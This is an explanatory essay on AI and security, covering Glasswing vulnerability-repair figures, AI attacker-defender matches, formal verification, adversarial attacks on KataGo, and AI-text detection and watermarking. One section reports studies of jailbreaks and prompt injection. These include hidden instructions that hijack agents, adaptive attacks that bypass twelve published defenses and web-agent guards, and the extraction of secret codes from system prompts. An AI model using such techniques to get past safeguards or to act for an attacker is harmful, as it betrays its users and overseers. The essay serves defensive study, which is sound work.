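Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of 0.6 percent, but most of those findings had never reached a maintainer who could repair them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, prefers the count of 629 patches, which is 12 percent of the 5,087 reports, and notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Cornelißen also mentions that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement, but Cornelißen runs a small competing search for flaws, so neither critic is entirely disinterested.

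Garrity had noticed the gap between the two counts of fixes in September, when the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger showed 202. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) suggested that the cause was careless record-keeping, possibly with an AI's help. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 fixes between September and November, so repairs had not stalled.

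They were still falling behind. A message by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves the figures from May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November 2 it had reported 3,491 more and learned of 532 more patches. The number of reports without a known fix therefore went from

1,596 − 97 = 1,499 to 5,087 − 629 = 4,458

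and about tripled in five months. Some of these reports are probably false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Slow repair is also normal. Before they had Mythos Preview, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28 percent of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, and many of Anthropic's reports were newer than that.

Finding real flaws had also become faster than reporting them. On the dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has not yet had the capacity to report many flaws it has confirmed. The people who could fix those flaws therefore may not know about them, while the growing number of duplicates suggests that others are finding some of the same ones.

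Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details. A long wait made sense when other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, but Anthropic thinks that is no longer true. The new deadline will be hard to meet, since some serious reports had already passed the 90-day limit. Anthropic gave those maintainers another 30 days. It can also extend the new deadline for software that takes longer to change, such as the programs that run critical infrastructure.

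### One maintainer and 372 reports

In October Anthropic opened a free scanner to open-source projects that asked for it, and some maintainers chose to receive results that no human had reviewed. One of them, known as pancake, maintains radare2 alone as a hobby. Radare2 is a tool for examining compiled programs and has more than a million lines of code.

In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in one email, two weeks after applying. Each explained a flaw and how to reproduce it, and none looked like a false alarm. This impressed pancake, who had already fixed everything an OpenAI security tool found in the code that year.

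The project's rules call for fixing and disclosing any known flaw within 24 hours. pancake's employer agreed to free up a couple of weeks, and with help from several AI models, pancake fixed about 200 of the flaws in four days. Anthropic had also suggested patches, but these often needed more work. Some fixed a symptom but not its cause, some didn't account for why the code was designed as it was, and others left the same mistake uncorrected a few lines away. Following up on a single report could uncover four more flaws. The original 372 grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would need a broader redesign.

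Few volunteers have an employer that will pay them to repair a hobby project, and few know as much about security as pancake. The curl project had a worse experience with the scanner. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, its developers judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

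Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. That seems inconsistent with curl's experience, but the scanner's reports had not gone through that review. The firms also count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, for instance because an attacker could never reach that part of the program. Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. In September, among the flaws both had rated, Claude had rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 percent.

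### Why both accounts can be right

Mosk and VulnCheck looked at different repairers. The Glasswing firms employ large security teams, own the code and can assign more people to fix it. When Anthropic searches open-source software, it creates work for people it does not employ, who may have an evening a week to spare. Mozilla needed more than 100 developers over about two months to prepare a Firefox release with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to pancake's blog post.

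Mosk's data also contain few of the flaws that are still unfixed, because firms usually publish a flaw together with its fix. Someone using only those data would therefore underestimate the backlog. Using VulnCheck's repair rate would lead to a large overestimate, because VulnCheck counts every unreviewed suspicion as a flaw waiting for a fix.

The same divide may appear in Mosk's figures. The flaws recorded for the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, rose from about 9 a month to 13 after the launch, then fell to 9.5. Google's rose from 70 to 671. One organization is weak evidence, especially since most open-source software is not recorded under the foundation's name, but excluding the foundation does raise Mosk's overall estimate.

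Giving defenders the model first therefore seems to have worked best where they could also repair the flaws. Anthropic has since combined Glasswing with another program and opened it to more defenders. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes experts who still regard repair as the main bottleneck, and wider access to better search tools would not remove it.

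### AI attackers and defenders on identical machines

Glasswing gave one side the better model. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI helps attackers or defenders more when both have the same model. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a website where people practice hacking. The two teams in each match got identical computers with deliberate flaws. Each team had one AI agent that tried to repair its own computer and another that tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

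Across the 23 matches, agents made 46 attempts at defending and 46 at attacking. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 25 attempts (54.3 percent), and attackers got in 13 times (28.3 percent). If the two jobs were equally hard, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

The defenders' advantage disappeared once they also had to keep the computer's services running, as a hospital or a bank would. A careless defender can close a hole by breaking the program that contains it, or lock out legitimate users by changing the wrong setting. Only 11 of the 46 defenses (23.9 percent) closed a hole and kept the services running. When the defender also had to keep every intruder out, the number fell to 7 (15.2 percent). Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, but with so few matches the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

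Some of these definitions of success are stricter than others. A computer with three flaws is still unsafe after one is repaired. But the strictest definition excludes computers that stayed safe without a repair. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers (72 percent), often because the attacking agent wasn't good enough.

The defenders started with full administrative control of their computer, as a system's builder or owner usually would, while the attackers had only its network address. In 15 minutes, that advantage was not enough to give the defenders a clear lead once they had to keep the services up. Claude Sonnet 4 is far weaker than current models, and the result might be different with better agents or more time. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for the company that makes the software the agents ran on, and they recommend that defenders adopt such software.

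### Why one missed flaw can be enough

A defender who repairs nearly everything can still lose, because the attacker may need only one of the flaws that are left. Take again a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that the defender has a 99 percent chance of finding and repairing each one, while the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding any that remain. For any particular flaw, the chance that the defender misses it and the attacker finds it is

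0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

If the flaws are independent of one another, the attacker's chance of ending up with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. To push that down to 1 percent, the defender would have to repair 99.98 percent of the flaws. Each improvement in searching removes fewer flaws than the last, but the defender needs those final few repairs to be safe.

Defenders can improve their odds by adding layers. If an attacker has to get through two separate programs like this one, the chance of getting through both is about 0.39 × 0.39, or 15 percent. Browsers use layers like this, so some of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox needed a second flaw. The benefit is smaller if both layers contain the same mistake.

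### Proving that a flaw is absent

*Formal verification* replaces the search for flaws with a mathematical proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. For example, a program might set aside 100 bytes of memory for a person's name without checking the name's length. A 101-byte name would overflow into memory that holds something else, and an attacker may be able to use the overflow to take control. A tester who tries a thousand ordinary names won't find the flaw. Testing every possible input is infeasible, since even a 100-byte file can take about 10²⁴¹ forms.

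To prove the program safe, someone first describes in logic what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The proof must then show that no input can make the program write outside the space it set aside. Without a length check, some input can, so the proof attempt gets stuck at a step that points to the flaw. A small, separate program checks every step of a finished proof, so the person or AI that wrote the proof does not have to be trustworthy.

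Formal verification used to take experts years, which ruled it out for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had overlooked for years. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it enormous numbers of random inputs. Claude turned some of those tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only the 239 places where a test feeds data into a library, and show only that inputs smaller than 64 megabytes cannot cause a crash or a memory error there.

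Glasswing's benefits depend partly on defenders having the stronger model, so they may shrink as rivals catch up. But within those limits, a correct proof that a program cannot overflow its memory remains just as effective against a stronger model.

But a proof covers only what it states. Claude's proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and of a RISC-V computer. Most phones and servers use other chips, so they run differently compiled versions of the same libraries. An application can also call a library in ways that none of the 239 tests do.

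Many dangerous flaws do not involve memory. In Mosk's data, memory errors made up 36 percent of the flaws in Glasswing firms' products. Anthropic's dashboard lists one flaw that let anyone become an administrator of the messaging program Rocket.Chat, and another in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let attackers forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A program can have either flaw without crashing. To rule out such flaws, someone would have to write down precisely who should be allowed to do what and prove that the program enforces those rules. That requires understanding how the code is supposed to work, and pancake found this understanding missing from many of the patches that arrived with the 372 reports.

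## Can developers make their own models withstand deliberate attack?

Claude's proofs concerned ordinary programs, in which a programmer chose each instruction for a reason. A language model is also a program, but its weights come from training, and nobody can write down in logic what it should do with every possible sentence. Developers who want a model to resist attack mostly try to break it themselves, train it further, and test it again.

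### Why failures are easier to find than to remove

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich by making changes to the picture that were too small for people to see. An input chosen to make a model fail is called an *adversarial example*.

White-box access makes such inputs much easier to find. An attacker who has the weights can run the calculation behind gradient descent the other way, leaving the weights alone and nudging every pixel in the direction that raises the error. Each nudge is tiny, but they all push the same way. Suppose that a very simple classifier multiplies each of 150,000 pixel values by a weight of about plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.005 in the worst direction, the total moves by

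150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 7.5

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only

√150,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02

A classifier can be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail on noise designed to fool it. Good results on ordinary pictures are little evidence that it can withstand such an attack.

The same access helps a developer much less in removing failures. One bad input proves that a model can fail, but to prove that it can't, the developer would have to rule out every bad input. Testing every possible message is as infeasible as testing every possible file. The developer can retrain the model on the bad inputs it has found, but can't be sure that this will also fix the ones it hasn't.

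Developers of image classifiers have often failed to make them withstand deliberate attack. *Position* (2025) describes how researchers trained classifiers on adversarial examples made in a single step, and attackers then switched to making them in several steps. Other researchers responded with a training method called defensive distillation, which attackers also broke. Some later defenses come with a mathematical proof that they resist attack, but the proof usually covers only changes to the image below a certain size, and attackers can make larger ones.

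A fair test of a defense needs an *adaptive attack*, one designed to break that particular defense by someone who knows how it works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to machine learning. Designers who attack their own defenses can still miss major weaknesses. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

### How a bad Go player beat KataGo

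The board game Go should be one of the easier domains for building a robust AI, because a player can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs are far better than any human. KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself and chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions can outplay the best humans with a few dozen visits.

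Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training this adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

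The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary, which exploited a different mistake. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and it does not detect the danger until the adversary is about to capture the whole group. The new adversary was trained with less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, and 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million.

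The adversary was otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*. So a weak program can beat a much stronger one that it has trained against, which matters for any plan to set one AI against another.

People could also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help, even when KataGo used 100,000 visits. Outplaying KataGo without such a method is still extremely hard. When the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, faced it in July 2026, Shin needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three, Guancha (2026) reported. Many observers had expected Shin to lose the series even with that head start.

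### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Wu began training KataGo against the ring trap in December 2022. A small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, started from positions in which the trap was already under way. Wu added more positions as online players discovered other versions of it. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues retrained that adversary, it won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

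Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's defense in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, after it had had much longer to work. A newly retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536, according to the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. Another adversary exploited a new mistake, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and ends up losing far more. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then trained one more adversary, which won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

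They also tried a more thorough method of their own. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo rarely lost to any adversary it had practiced against, as long as it searched a little. They then tested it against the last adversary in the series, which it had not practiced against, and against one they had trained separately.

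| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | Under 14% |
| December 2023, with Wu's defense, against the two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
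| The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |

The last two rows come from one adversary, and *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, reports the steep drop between them. The nine rounds of training made KataGo harder for an adversary with little compute to beat, as long as KataGo searched heavily. It was still not safe, since the adversary with more compute won 42 percent of games at 16 times as many visits.

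The third defense replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a new Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained it to about the level of top professionals. An adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at a lower setting. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from training only on games of self-play, because a program that never sets this trap rarely has to escape it.

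Their cost figures help to explain why the developer keeps falling behind. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as teaching KataGo to beat them. Once someone has found an attack, then, defending against it is cheap, and D/A is only about 1/18. But a developer that wants to be ready beforehand has to pay for finding the attack as well, which makes the ratio

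(18 + 1) ÷ 18 ≈ 1.06

A developer could accept that ratio if there were only a few attacks to find, but after nine rounds the researchers were still finding new versions of the ring trap. These versions look much alike to a human player. A beginner can learn to avoid them from a short explanation, while KataGo seems to have learned each one separately.

Tseng and colleagues suggest finding a wider variety of attacks more efficiently, or updating the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. The second idea would suit a developer that runs its model only on its own computers, because it can update every copy that attackers train against. All of these adversaries trained against unchanging copies of KataGo, which Wu cannot prevent because anyone can download the program.

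KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions training throughout 2025 to fix blind spots, and in 2026 the project released transformer networks that the Go website AI Sensei, in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, found significantly stronger. It is unclear how well they resist the ring trap, but the result with the earlier transformer suggests that the new design alone will not have fixed the problem.

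### Twelve defenses for language models

Attackers use text against language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a hotel review. If the model is an agent that can send messages or pay bills, it may then act for the attacker.

In October 2025, 14 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the broadest test of defenses against both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack method that seemed most promising. Their automated methods all propose an input, score the result and use the score to improve the next attempt. The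 researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that mark or repeat what the model should obey | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that looks for malicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
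| A hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, 95% for MELON |

A fixed test can be very misleading. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time, while attacks that adapted to it succeeded 96 percent of the time. Knowing how a defense works also helps an attacker. MELON, another defense, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, something it read probably prompted the action. Nasr and colleagues' attack program got past MELON in 76 percent of cases without a description of the defense and in 95 percent with one.

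At least with current methods, a developer's access to its language model's weights is a smaller advantage over outsiders than research on images would suggest. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word at once, which can alter a model's behavior unpredictably. The researchers found that methods using the weights were unreliable, and they generally recommend searching through text directly. Their automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selection of cases, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

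Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and many attempts, so these rates measure whether a determined attacker can get through, not how often a casual one does. They say detectors are still worth having against unsophisticated attacks, and that the designer of a defense is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. That may be true, but the designers of these 12 defenses still published them with weaknesses that the attacks exploited.

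Training works better when the attacks keep changing along with the model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model and an attacking model against each other, much like the nine rounds with KataGo. The success rate of one well-known automated jailbreak method fell from 45 to 7 percent, and that of another, which uses the model's weights, fell from 62 to 25 percent. Nobody had redesigned either method to beat this defense, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

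### How well safeguards in released models hold up

Companies combine several safeguards in the models they sell, and these stop many attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with an automated attacker that adapts to its target. In tests of prompt injection against coding agents, the attacker succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred, according to results quoted in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

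If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, the attacker would succeed within a hundred attempts with probability

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The true figure, 63 percent, is far lower, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. More than a third of the situations withstood all hundred attempts. But an attacker who can try repeatedly, or against many users, needs to succeed only in the easy ones. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, but OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

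Models from three companies did poorly in a narrower test. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secret codes into the instructions that a company gives a model before a customer starts chatting. An AI attacker then posed as the customer and made ten attempts per round to get the codes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three within 10 rounds with their default safeguards on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three, but took up to 300 rounds. The researchers had added no other protection, and a sensible company would not put secret codes in those instructions.

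### Checks outside the model

Web programmers faced a similar problem in the 2000s. Attackers typed database commands into online forms, and the database ran them because it received the programmer's command and the visitor's text as a single string. Narisetty and colleagues recall that programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database would never treat one as the other, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text.

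A language model reads everything as one stream of text, and no one has found a reliable way to make it keep instructions apart from data. Developers can, however, put an ordinary program between the model and the outside world. When a user asks an agent to pay the plumber, this program could allow payment only to the plumber. An instruction hidden in an email could fool the model as easily as before, but the program would block a payment to anyone else.

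*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses for agents, including several of this kind. An AI wrote and revised each attack over six rounds, learning only how often each version had worked. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time on agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. PIGuard, the detector that had done best against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, stopped every attack in the standard collection but let through 28.0 percent of the adaptive ones. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given request, let through 7.7 percent.

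Two of the researchers, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, had helped design PIGuard, so in this case designers did break their own defense. But Nasr and colleagues had already broken it, with a higher success rate.

The stronger checks often stopped agents from doing useful work. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2 percent of their ordinary tasks without a defense and 45.6 percent with one called DRIFT. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of information came from, was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and another system, ROPE, lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points. Members of the team also designed DRIFT and ROPE, so they had an interest in the comparison's results.

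Attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. Without a defense, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3 percent of the time when the user spelled out exactly what to do, and 87.5 percent of the time when the user said something like "do everything on my to-do list". With a request like that, an attacker can write the malicious instruction as one more item on the list, where it doesn't look suspicious to a detector. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11 percent even for vague requests. Progent and DRIFT did this partly by letting the agent look things up but not change anything, which is safe but may leave tasks on the list unfinished.

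Other tests provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Narisetty and colleagues tried Progent on a small open-weight model. It cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent. An attack they designed specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. They tested only one such attack and describe the result as a single small data point.

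Deep and colleagues added a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions, and they reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Every defense that relied on the model itself failed within 300 rounds. The filter's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the filter and the researchers' test for leaks searched only for the exact text. Both would have missed a code that a model gave away in altered form. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells AI security checks.

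A check that is separate from the model can still fail. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defenses for agents that browse the web, including separate detectors and a guard that reviews each action before the agent takes it. Attackers who knew how the defenses worked and had up to ten rounds of feedback from the defense succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average, using ordinary-looking pop-ups. But the guard and several of the detectors were themselves AI models judging content that the attacker had written. Progent's check applies fixed rules to the action, so an attacker cannot persuade it, although an AI model writes those rules and could get them wrong.

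Fixed rules require someone to specify in advance which actions are acceptable, and that gets harder as people give agents longer and vaguer tasks. A rule about payments can't detect dangerous advice in a written answer, so jailbreaks need other defenses. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it without the rules.

This kind of defense hardly depends on having built the model. Progent can work with an existing agent without changes to its internals, so a bank could use it with a model from any developer. The bank may even be able to use it better than the developer could, because it knows which payments its customers normally make.

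### Whether a defense always exists

The record so far could mean that good defenses are impossible or just that nobody has found them. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved a theorem that partly addresses this. It concerns tasks in which a model sorts inputs into two classes, such as approving or rejecting a loan. For nearly every such task that a computer can learn, at least one of these exists:

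- A *defense*. Whoever trains the model can make sure that it either answers chosen inputs well or detects that someone is attacking it, without raising false alarms on normal inputs. This works even if the attacker has the weights, but only if the attacker has much less computing power.
- A *watermark*. Whoever trains the model can give it to someone else and later send ordinary-looking questions that the recipient will too often get wrong. The trainer can use these questions to recognize the model. The recipient can't avoid the mistakes without far more computing power.
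- A *transferable attack*. Someone can produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every model that anyone with similar computing power could train.

The proof uses a game in which Alice trains a model and sends it to Bob with some questions. Bob tries to answer them correctly or show that they are not normal questions. If he has a strategy that usually works, a developer can turn it into a defense. If he doesn't, the questions are hard for him either because of the model Alice gave him or because they are hard for everyone. If the model is the reason, Alice has a watermark, since someone who trained a fresh model could answer the questions. If they are hard for everyone, she has a transferable attack.

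In two of the three cases, training the model gives the trainer an advantage, because the trainer can either protect it or detect anyone else's use of it. In the third, a transferable attack works as well against the trainer as against anyone else. The theorem does not determine which case applies to a given task, and some tasks allow both a watermark and a defense. Głuch and colleagues proved that sufficiently simple tasks always have a defense, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. They also used encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack, though that task falls slightly outside the theorem because one input can have several right answers. The word "nearly" is needed because the formal guarantee can fail for inputs of some sizes. The theorem does not cover writing text or operating a computer, because these are not two-way sorting tasks.

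Even where it promises a defense, the defender needs an enormous advantage in computing. As a rule of thumb, resisting an attacker who can do T operations takes about T² operations. A model that took 10²⁴ operations to train would be safe from an attacker limited to about

√10²⁴ = 10¹²

operations, which a laptop can do in less than a minute. The cheapest adversary against KataGo used 0.13 percent of its training compute. For a model of this size, 0.13 percent would be about 10²¹ operations, a billion times more than the defense allows for.

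## Can a developer recognize what its own model wrote?

A developer that cannot make its model withstand attack may still be able to recognize the model's writing. That would help people trace fake news, spam or a student's essay to its source. Machine-learning researchers first made a clear case for the builder's advantage in work on this kind of detection.

### Grover as the best detector of Grover

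*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a language model that writes a fake news article to match a given headline, date and news site name. When Grover rewrote stories from propaganda sites, paid raters trusted its versions more than the originals, by 2.42 to 2.19 on a three-point scale.

The researchers then looked for the program that could best tell Grover's articles from real ones. They trained each candidate on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested it on 8,000 others. To turn Grover itself into a detector, they added a small layer that takes the model's internal state at the end of an article and outputs "human" or "machine". This detector was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best alternative.

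Size explains much of that gap. The largest Grover had 1.5 billion weights, while none of its rivals had more than 355 million. A Grover of about the rivals' size classified the largest Grover's articles with 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for the best rival. So more than half of the gap came from using a bigger model, and the rest from using the same kind of model that wrote the articles.

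The reason a similar model helps lies in how Grover picks words. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the program draws one at random. If the program may draw any word, it sometimes draws a very odd one, and the article drifts further from normal English as it goes on. The researchers therefore let it choose only from the likeliest words, which together make up, say, 96 percent of the probability. People have no such restriction. If a human writer uses one of the excluded words 4 percent of the time, the chance of writing 100 words without any of them is

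0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017

and for 500 words it is about one in 700 million. Grover's articles never contain an excluded word. But the excluded words change at every step and depend on Grover's own probabilities, so a different model puts the boundary in the wrong place.

Anyone with a copy of Grover can calculate those probabilities, whether or not they built it. Zellers and colleagues argued that the public would have little recourse against such generators if developers kept them private, and they shared Grover with other researchers. Keeping it private would have done little to stop an adversary, who by their estimate could collect the data and train a similar model for about $35,000. Their detector also identified articles by GPT-2, which OpenAI built, with 96 percent accuracy.

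A detector needs examples to learn from. With at most 256 articles by the large Grover, its accuracy stayed around 50 percent, no better than guessing. Adding articles by a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78 percent. A developer can generate as many examples as it likes, but so can anyone else who can run the model.

### A limit on every detector

OpenAI had all of these assets and still failed to build a reliable detector of AI-written text. In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, it released a classifier that, in its own tests, caught only 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy. Its task was harder than Grover's, since it was meant to detect text from other developers' models as well as OpenAI's own.

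*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit that applies to every detector, including a developer's own. The limit relates how good a detector is, measured by *AUROC*, to how different AI and human writing are, measured by *total variation distance* (TV). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TV is the largest gap any test could find between the shares of AI and human texts it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

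Suppose that a detector wrongly flags a share x of human texts. By the definition of TV, it can catch at most x + TV of the AI texts, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the average share caught as x goes from 0 to 1. Averaging the ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector reaches

0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68

A teacher who accepts a 1 percent risk of accusing an honest student would catch at most 21 percent of AI-written essays. Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance between human and AI text to shrink as models became better at imitating people.

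*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that the limit depends on how much text the detector is given. Unless the two kinds of writing are identical, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. If a feature appears in 60 percent of AI texts and 40 percent of human ones (a TV of 0.2), someone judging a single text by this feature is right 60 percent of the time. Someone who has 101 independent texts from the same source and goes by the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This helps a platform investigating a spam account more than a teacher with one short essay. Longer texts also help. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports a theoretical estimate that about 500 words should be enough even when TV is very small.

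*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* also describes the ideal detector, which compares the probability that the AI would write a given text with the probability that a person would. A developer that knows the user's prompt can calculate the AI's probability exactly, but it can't calculate the full comparison because nobody has a formula for the human probability.

Being able to generate something and being able to evaluate it are separate abilities, at least in principle. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) cites proofs, based on standard assumptions in computer science, that a program can produce samples easily even though nobody can feasibly calculate how probable a given sample was. There are also sources whose probabilities are easy to calculate but which are hard to sample from. Language models avoid the difficulty of calculating probabilities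 because they generate text by computing a probability for each next word.

### A key that only the developer holds

Instead of relying on existing differences, a developer can add a *watermark* to its model's output, a hidden statistical pattern that a key holder can recognize. Tewari points out that watermark detection, unlike the other methods, needs the developer's cooperation, and that it can remain reliable even as models get better at imitating people.

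John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple watermark in 2023, which Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, explain. Before the model picks each word, a formula combines the secret key with the preceding words and marks part of the vocabulary, say half, as favored. The program then slightly raises the favored words' chances. A different set is favored at every step, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can reconstruct each set and count how many favored words the text contains. If G of the N words are favored, and a share γ would be favored by chance, the score is

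z = (G − γN) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)N)

In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary favored, chance alone would give about 100 favored words. If the text has 130,

z = (130 − 100) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 texts written without the key would score that high. A 50-word text with the same proportion of favored words would score only about 2.1, a score that roughly one in 60 texts would reach by chance.

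The watermark key gives the developer an advantage over everyone else, but like a cryptographic trapdoor, it works only because the developer planted it. For a long time, many developers did not use watermarks. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests from 2025 that found no significant evidence of watermarks in popular public models.

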